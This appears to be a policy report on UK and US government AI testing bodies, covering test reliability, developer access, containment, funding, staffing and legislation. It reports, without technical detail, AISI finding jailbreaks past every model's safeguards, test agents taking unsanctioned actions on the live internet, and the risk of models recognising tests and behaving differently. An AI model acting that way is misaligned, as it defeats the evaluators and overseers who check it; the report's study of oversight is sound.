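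The imprecision matters less if the agency only wants to know whether a model can complete the attack, because three successes prove that it can. Even if the model's true success rate were only 11 per cent, a criminal who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Failures are much harder to interpret. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Bringing that risk below 5 per cent takes 29 attempts, or 299 if the model succeeds one time in a hundred. At 100 million tokens each, 299 attempts on a single network would use about 30 billion tokens. AISI could reasonably stop at ten because it was comparing models and tracking progress, but an agency that meant to grant a licence because a model had failed would have to pay for many more.

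Even 299 attempts would measure only how reliably the model beats one network with one set of instructions and tools. In May AISI had only two such networks, so it left them out of its estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing.

### The tests AISI built, and how models outgrow them

The AI Security Institute (AISI) largely uses its own methods. It developed Inspect, a software toolkit that gives a model tasks, records its attempts and scores them. In June 2026 it released an "Engineering Playbook" and began publishing more of the software behind its evaluations. Outside cybersecurity, AISI compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. It also tests models on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers.

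Its people are also good at breaking safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, describes their search for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. The time they took to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

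Comparing models with humans is the slowest part of this work. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model has an 80 per cent success rate. It estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. To calculate this, AISI needs to know how long each task takes a person. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and few people have attempted any of the six under timed conditions.

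In the spring, Mythos Preview solved all six of these long tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Both models far exceeded both trends. AISI's tests were too short to measure the models properly, and it could not tell whether the results reflected a one-off jump or a faster trend.

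AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit because without it the models succeed so often that no time horizon can be calculated, and it acknowledges that the limit understates their ability. The limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but a licensing agency would need a test that pushes each model as far as an attacker could. AISI's own network tests allow 40 times as many tokens, and the models' performance was still improving as they neared that limit.

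The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) answer is to build harder tests, including networks with active monitoring and live responses to an intrusion. It will presumably have to keep doing so, and each new set will need experts to design it and other experts to take it. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because they are sensitive, so outside scientists can check only part of them.

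### What only the developer can supply

AISI can write its own tests but can't make a frontier model, so it can test one before release only if the developer shares it. In spring 2026, the British government was the only one outside the United States known to have had access to a preview of Mythos, according to the Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks*.

The developer chooses which checkpoint testers receive, as well as whether to supply a model without safeguards. Mythos Preview's results differed between April and May because the version changed under the same product name, and AISI remarked that notable jumps in ability do not always require a new release. An agency that had approved the April checkpoint would have had to decide whether its approval covered the later one.

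Developers have given testers more access for safeguard tests. On 6 October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart on strengthening their protections. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI had already drawn attention to the "deep system access" that developers provided. A tester who knows how a filter works can find its gaps faster, and so can find them before an attacker does.

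Information about training is harder to replace with testing. Only the developer knows whether the model was trained on tasks like AISI's, which could inflate its score, or whether its training could have taught it to recognise a test and behave differently. Testers can look for signs of either, but they would learn more from the training records.

A developer's internal records may matter most, because developers now use their strongest models in their own research. AISI cited some figures from these records in its November letter to the prime minister, and the business magazine Inc. Russia summarised them. By August, Claude models were doing most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools) whose daily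 output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI could not have found any of this by testing a model, however skilled its testers. It had to take the companies' word for much of it, and it acknowledged in the letter that many of the statistics came from the developers' internal assessments.

### Access without legal powers

AISI has no right to any of these things. It is a research body inside a government department, and ministers could create it, rename it and move it to the Cabinet Office without an act of Parliament. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI is not a regulator. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company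 disagree about safety. Its list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of statutory powers over access and the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The voluntary system had a slow start. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were preparing to release new models without giving the institute early access, and that Anthropic had already released one without early access in March. Anthropic later shared a model with the institute before launch. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called Anthropic's public disclosure of this "a rare move".

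Access improved over the next two years, then shrank quickly in September 2026, although British law had not changed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), British officials saw the decision as aligning with the Trump administration, and some in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models.

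AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, shortly before its public release that same week. A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited this test when reporters asked about Mythos 5.1, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story published by AJ Bell. AISI had no say over whether OpenAI released the model. Within three weeks even this access was in doubt, because the White House had reportedly asked that American officials test new models first. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

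In a single week, AISI examined one leading company's newest model but could not examine its main rival's. A licensing agency would have to apply the same tests to both companies, and it could refuse to decide on an application from a company that would not cooperate.

Developers also influence what the public hears. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview after Anthropic had announced the model, and a tester with access to an unreleased product has little choice but to wait. Developers can influence what private evaluators publish too. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He didn't name the evaluator. A company may have good reasons to remove trade secrets or details useful to attackers,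 but readers of a redacted report can't tell whether it did.

Legislation could settle some of this. The campaign group ControlAI says the government has already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, and it wants the resulting regulator to license developers. AISI has not asked for such a role. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said AISI did not want to "mandate requirements" and offered expertise for an industry-wide effort on standards. Burnham took the same approach in November, asking developers to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

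A British access law would also have limited reach. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most developers would probably comply to keep their customers. This would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first supplied it only to vetted organisations in the United States, so there were no British sales to forbid.

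### Keeping a model contained during a test

A testing body also has to control the model while testing it. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic later explained that its model had deliberately been run without its usual safeguards and with internet access, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya.

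Testers will often want to give internet access to a version of the model that refuses nothing, since realistic tasks may require it to download tools or look things up. They then instruct this version, which is more dangerous than anything the public will use, to attack something.

An agency doing this for every new model would need test networks with no route to the outside world, or routes only to approved addresses. It would also need staff or software to watch each run and stop it if necessary, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. If an agent reached a stranger's computer anyway, someone would have to find the owner and explain what happened. Complete isolation is awkward when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the tester has to keep a connection open to them. Isolation also makes the test less realistic, which could lead the agency to underestimate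 what the model can do.

A developer that hesitates to give the agency a model without safeguards may be trying to avoid embarrassment, but it may also be reasonably worried about the agency's security. The agency would have to meet containment standards at least as strict as those it imposed on applicants, and someone outside the agency should check that it did.

### Whether dependence makes the findings unreliable

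Critics can reasonably argue that a tester who relies on a company's goodwill cannot be trusted to judge it. The developer picks the model, the checkpoint and the date, and it holds the records that would show whether those choices were misleading. AISI wants access to the next model, so its staff may hesitate to publish a finding that could jeopardise that access. A developer might even welcome an alarming result, since a government report that its model is very good at hacking also advertises the model's ability. AISI's April findings on Mythos Preview did support Anthropic's claims about its own product.

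AISI designed the tests, so Anthropic could not arrange for Mythos to pass them except by training it on similar tasks. AISI also found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the April checkpoint of Mythos had, which undercut the idea that Mythos was unique. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. A company selling an exceptional model would not have chosen this message. Anthropic also later supplied a stronger checkpoint, which is some evidence that it was not hiding its best version.

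AISI has also published findings that developers would not like, including its bypasses of every system's safeguards and its report on the August tests. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks after that report, though more likely because of American pressure than because of the report, since the White House reportedly made its request to OpenAI too. Nothing public shows that AISI softened a result to keep its access, but outsiders would find it hard to know if it had.

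AISI's dependence on developers casts more doubt on its negative findings than on its positive ones. When a model takes over a simulated network, the developer's choice of checkpoint hardly matters, because a better one would presumably do at least as well. When a model fails to do so, the developer may have supplied an early checkpoint, left some safeguards on, or allowed too little time, and testers cannot rule out these explanations without the developer's records. This doubt therefore most affects findings that a model is safe enough to release, which are the ones a licence would rest on.

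Legal powers would help an agency here. It could demand a specified version, require a signed account of the model's training, and punish false statements. An applicant that sent the wrong checkpoint would only delay its own release. But officials would still need to know which documents to ask for and how to spot gaps in them. Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside the developers, where they could see internal records. These experts would need some safeguards to keep them independent of the people they check.

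### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, told the prime minister that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

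Much of De Zoete and Burnikell's concern was about developers using models to build the next models. According to Inc. Russia's summary, they argued that even partial automation could cause trouble. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check the work, and errors those models miss may carry over into the next generation. The two also noted that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot verify whether developers keep to their own limits. AISI plans voluntary draft standards on monitoring, transparency about automated research, and risk management.

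They did not know when progress would speed up or by how much, and they thought that shortages of computing power and new training data, or models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it down.

The lack of reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on stronger models does not show that they will fail. A research institute can leave the question open, but a licensing agency would have to decide on each application. If its statute allowed it to approve only models it had found to be safe, it would have no sound basis for approving a substantially more capable one. It would have to refuse every such application or quietly lower its standard of proof.

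Parliament could give the agency a narrower task, such as certifying that a named checkpoint, with named safeguards, had failed to complete a set of attacks within a stated number of attempts and a stated token budget. AISI could already write most of such a certificate for a cyber risk. The certificate would lapse when the developer changed the checkpoint, and perhaps when attackers could afford more tokens. AISI has always found a way past safeguards, so the agency could certify only how much skilled effort that took. Someone would then have to decide how many hours are enough. The Commons committee listed missing definitions of acceptable harm first among its ten gaps, and argued that such decisions belong to a government accountable to Parliament.

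A certificate issued at release would also come late. AISI wrote in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and the November letter warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Some of these models may never be released, so an agency that licensed only public releases would never receive an application for them.

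## The US testing centre: money, staff and political control

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so a US testing body avoids AISI's problem of examining foreign firms that have no obligation to cooperate with it. But CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a fraction of AISI's money and staff. In 2026 it also lost two directors in three months and stopped publishing its assessments of models.

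### From safety institute to standards centre

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department founded CAISI in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies mostly adopt NIST's standards by choice, and NIST does not license products. This arrangement suited a new institute that needed developers to cooperate, but gave it no power over a developer that refused.

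The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements in 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. The American and British institutes also agreed that year to work together, and before it ended they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in hacking, biology and software development, and they published the results together. Joint testing lets a small body improve its evidence for little money, because two teams with different tests are less likely to miss the same ability. If developers now withhold new models from AISI, as the White House reportedly asked them to do in September 2026, American officials will lose the British results as well.

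Kelly left after a year, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would replace the institute, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to assess American and foreign AI systems, lead work on standards, and act as the industry's main contact in government for testing.

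CAISI kept testing models after its change of name, which had suggested a retreat from that work. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allowed testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies could take part.

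Forty evaluations is a lot for a small team, though the number doesn't show how thorough they were. An evaluation could take a few days of standard questions or several weeks of trying to break into a simulated network. Still, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a survey from July 2026, reports that CAISI is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. An American agency can evidently attract such people too, at least in small numbers.

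### What $10 million buys

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. The loan was spread evenly over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million. The loan period and the 2026 fiscal year both ended on 30 September, which may explain why a November Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives only the $10 million.

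The loan also explains most of the disagreement about how far CAISI's funding trails AISI's. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets around $80 million. Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies a little under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million. AISI spends about £66 million a year, which is between $80 million and $90 million at any exchange rate from $1.21 to $1.36 to the pound, so both ratios are about right. If Britain spreads the additional £120 million it promised in October over three years, CAISI's $10 million will be about one-thirteenth of AISI's budget.

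Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but gave no number for CAISI. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that bodies like these employ one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so AISI probably has at least 110 people in total, and CAISI perhaps 30 to 40.

The Institute for Progress's costs give a similar answer. It assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and the running of the organisation around him. It then adds 10 per cent for other overheads, and on top of that 10 per cent for contractors and 8 per cent for computing power. The cost per person is therefore

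$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

At that price, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22.

### Federal pay and the ways round it

The US government pays most of its office staff and scientists on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. In 2025 the highest salary on it in Washington was $195,200, because the law caps it at the pay of a certain rank of political appointee. AISI's top advertised salary, which includes an allowance on top of a civil service salary, is close to that at £145,000, or between $175,000 and $197,000 at the exchange rates above.

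The Institute for Progress says CAISI would need to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more than the cap, and names two ways to do so. NIST can create "scientific and professional" or "senior level" posts, which sit above the General Schedule. In 2025 these posts could pay up to $225,700, which was $30,500 (16 per cent) above the cap. NIST can also use the excepted service, a category of federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a plan for a larger CAISI, also proposes retention bonuses and direct-hire authority. Direct hiring lets an agency appoint a qualified person without scoring and ranking every applicant, which makes hiring faster but does not raise the salary.

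If an AI developer offered a researcher $400,000 a year, to take an illustrative figure, choosing one of the government's best-paid scientific posts instead would mean earning $174,300 a year less and giving up any shares.

CAISI can also borrow people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies take staff on temporary assignment from universities and non-profit organisations, though not from companies such as OpenAI. Other agencies can lend their own specialists. The Institute for Progress calls these solutions piecemeal, and even the cheapest version of CAISI it describes would need more than these.

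CAISI has a more basic problem than AISI because its $10 million appropriation is too small to pay many people competitive salaries. Giving 22 people another $100,000 each would cost $2.2 million, over a fifth of the appropriation, not counting any extra benefits. Congress would have to raise the budget before better hiring rules could make much difference.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He was the kind of director that a testing body finds hard to recruit. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

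Mitchell's account, from 23 April, is milder. She reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else, and a department official thanked him and said it had decided to go in a different direction. In either account, Burns's former employer seems to have counted against him after it had quarrelled with the government. AI specialists with experience of frontier models have usually worked for one of a few companies, so a government that excluded people for this reason would lose a good part of an already small pool.

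The department chose Chris Fall instead. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He knew how government science works, but unlike Burns he did not come from a developer. On 20 July the department confirmed to Axios that he was resigning (*Scoop*, 2026). An official said the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but in April a Commerce spokesman had announced him as the next director without mentioning a time limit.

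Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of CAISI while also running the rest of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent successor "in the coming weeks", but had not done so by 8 November, sixteen weeks later.

AISI also lost most of its leaders in 2026, but mainly for personal or routine reasons, whereas CAISI's troubles began with the White House. Those troubles are also more likely to put off good candidates for director, who now know that a director can be gone within a week for reasons unrelated to his work.

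### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review system for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The order gave much of the technical work to bodies other than the testing centre. It told the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

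A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

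Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. He also wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, which suggests he saw the new arrangement as a possible replacement for CAISI.

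The administration has a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals. AISI withholds such details and part of its methods but still publishes models' success rates, and CAISI could do the same.

A chemistry benchmark called DualChem appeared on 28 October, but it was a different kind of publication and did not end the halt. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published it under a research agreement signed with the centre in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Government officials chose the subject. DualChem has 600 questions, such as how to synthesise a substance, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average,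 and the best model got about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

DualChem is a test, and the published results came from Scale. CAISI still had not published its own assessment of a particular model, and eleven days later the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The collaboration does show that CAISI could keep technical work going through changes of leadership, but the first benchmark came 20 months after the agreement, a long time when new models arrive every few weeks.

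The halt makes CAISI's competence hard to judge. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's testers were less skilled, had less time, or passed on their findings in secret. In July, Mitchell quoted Anthropic in *SCOOP* as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it had just persuaded the government to lift export controls on its models. If CAISI can't publish, the public may hear of its findings only when they suit a developer.

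Secrecy probably also hurts recruitment. AISI advertises permission to publish as a benefit of working there. A young scientist who spends two years at CAISI may have little to show a future employer.

### Closer to the White House

Trump signed another order on 29 September, telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI's name soon changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By 4 October he had also named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. They are director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. CBS News' *Trump announces formation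 of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the four would answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force began with no budget and no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). CAISI therefore still formally belonged to NIST and the Commerce Department, but in practice it was moving towards the White House. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

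Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Events in 2026 give these concerns some support, since the White House had already removed a director and stopped the reports. Ferguson is also in an awkward position, because he is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models, while helping to lead a body that is supposed to coordinate with the companies. A developer that wanted a favourable result might well decide to lobby the White House instead of improving its safeguards.

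Others argue that CAISI would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Nobody is legally obliged to listen to it, so it may need a powerful patron. Transformer described CAISI as only peripheral to the government's decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, even though Fall had reportedly been briefed on the technical abilities of the model in question and his staff seem to have tested it. CAISI's evidence might have counted for more if its staff had had regular access to the people making such decisions. Kupor's presence could also help, because his office controls several of the special hiring routes.

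Johnson wrote in July, however, that the White House had raised CAISI's importance, making it one of the main ways to judge which models were a real step up in ability. Both accounts could be true if officials relied on CAISI to assess what a model could do but decided how to respond for other reasons.

British experience also shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government without being ruined by it. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office. According to Transformer, such links have given AISI more influence across government than CAISI has. But AISI kept publishing unwelcome findings, and people outside government could see whether ministers had acted on them. CAISI's new arrangement combines informal reporting with secrecy, so if an official asked its staff to change a finding, there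 might be no public record of either version.

So far there is more evidence for the critics' view. The director has been removed and publication has stopped, but the extra money has not arrived. In November, CAISI's allocation was still $10 million. The optimists could still prove right if the next budget is much larger and the reports resume.

### What a larger CAISI would cost

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a body called CAISI+ in 2025. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, and would employ 80–150 technical staff. By law, its director would be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks.

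Much of the set-up cost would presumably go on secure computing. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The federation therefore wants a facility disconnected from outside networks and able to resist attack by a foreign state. The facility need not be large, as the proposal cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used about 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. The federation argues that without such a facility CAISI could not safely hold the internals of a frontier model, which would severely limit its tests. It wanted construction to begin within 12 to 18 months so that the facility could reach full capacity by early 2027, but CAISI is nowhere near that.

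The Institute for Progress offers a cheaper plan with two versions. For $26 million a year, CAISI could run basic evaluations and set minimum standards. For $84 million, it could carry out every task set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go on developing tests and standards, $13.7 million on monitoring the field and running the tests, and only about $6 million on computing power.

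The larger figure is probably too low for a licensing agency that had to judge every frontier model, because the agency would need to keep most of its test-builders permanently. The Institute for Progress assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, freeing the engineers who build them for other work. AISI's experience suggests that tests need updating sooner, since its hacking tasks had become too easy for the best models by spring 2026.

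The most useful point in the plan is that the administration could expand CAISI without waiting for Congress. About 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion that funds NIST's laboratories is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take under a tenth of that money, although NIST's other scientists would lose it. A separate Commerce Department fund could cover one-off costs. The Institute for Progress also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and partnerships at NIST. That could help with recruitment, but a licensing agency should be wary of accepting money from applicants.

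The president's 2027 budget request was smaller, at $27 million, and officials prepared it before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The table compares these sums with two bills in Congress, using the Institute for Progress's cost figure of about $454,000 per person.

| Funding | Amount per year | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation alone | $10 million | 22 |
| 2026 appropriation and loan | $15 million | 33 |
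| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 44 |
| President's 2027 request | $27 million | 59 |
| Institute for Progress, full plan | $84 million | 185 |
| Great American AI Act, draft | $100 million | 220 |

Only the last two would bring CAISI near the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues thought a closely involved US agency would need. Even the president's request would leave CAISI smaller than AISI is now.

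### The bills in Congress after the elections

The Great American AI Act, a draft by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. An authorisation only sets a spending limit, so the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, which most Democrats thought too broad a provision. Transformer judged in July that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

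The AI Security and Innovation Act has gone further. The House Science Committee worked through it in the last week of June. It would write CAISI's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. In wider discussions, some members have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, or to the departments of State or War. One argument for a move is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding a profitable model dangerous.

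Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a president to abolish and might reassure recruits who worry about their jobs. It would do less about the problems of 2026. Unless the law also gave the director a fixed term and required CAISI to publish its reports, a director could still lose the post after four days and officials could still stop the reports. According to Transformer, the bill mostly lets CAISI continue its current work with a little more money and stability.

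A third bill would put the expertise in the NSA instead. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed the deadline.

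This comes close to licensing, which Trump's June order expressly ruled out. The NSA has cleared staff, secure computers and skilled hackers, so it would start far ahead of CAISI on cyber risks. Its expertise in biology is less obvious, and it is even less likely than CAISI to publish. Congress would also be starting again with a new testing body, even though CAISI already has agreements with the developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations.

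The elections of 3 November made legislation more likely but did not settle which bill would pass. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they will control the committees that set CAISI's budget, including the one responsible for the House ceiling that kept it at $20 million. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Any expansion of CAISI will therefore need some Republican support.

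That support exists. Obernolte, Lawler and Budd are all Republicans, as is one of the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety. But it may not last. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of companies that use AI to build more AI. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them all.

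## The US government's decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days and got OpenAI to hold back a third. Congress had not created a licensing system for AI, but the Commerce Department told a company that it needed government approval before foreigners could use its models, and later lifted the requirement. This is the closest the United States has come to a licence decision on an AI model.

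### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed his executive order on AI and security after shelving a nearly identical draft. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divided the work mainly among three bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks.

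| Body | Its job under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate the patches; help to write the tests and the voluntary framework |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Help to write both; its director makes the final determination |
| CISA | Help to write both; issue binding instructions on protecting civilian federal networks; help hospitals, banks and utilities to get security tools |
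| Commerce, through the director of NIST | Advise on the tests and the framework |

The three bodies had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered, give the government up to 30 days' access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. Because the threshold concerned only hacking, a model excellent at biology but poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

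AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* noted that the order divided the testing among national security bodies instead of centring it on CAISI, which was involved only through its parent agency, NIST.

The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA's director determines. According to Budd (2026), he decides when to share assessments with developers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), he decides which models are covered. The second reading fits better, because the order uses "determine" for the threshold and the designation but not for sharing assessments.

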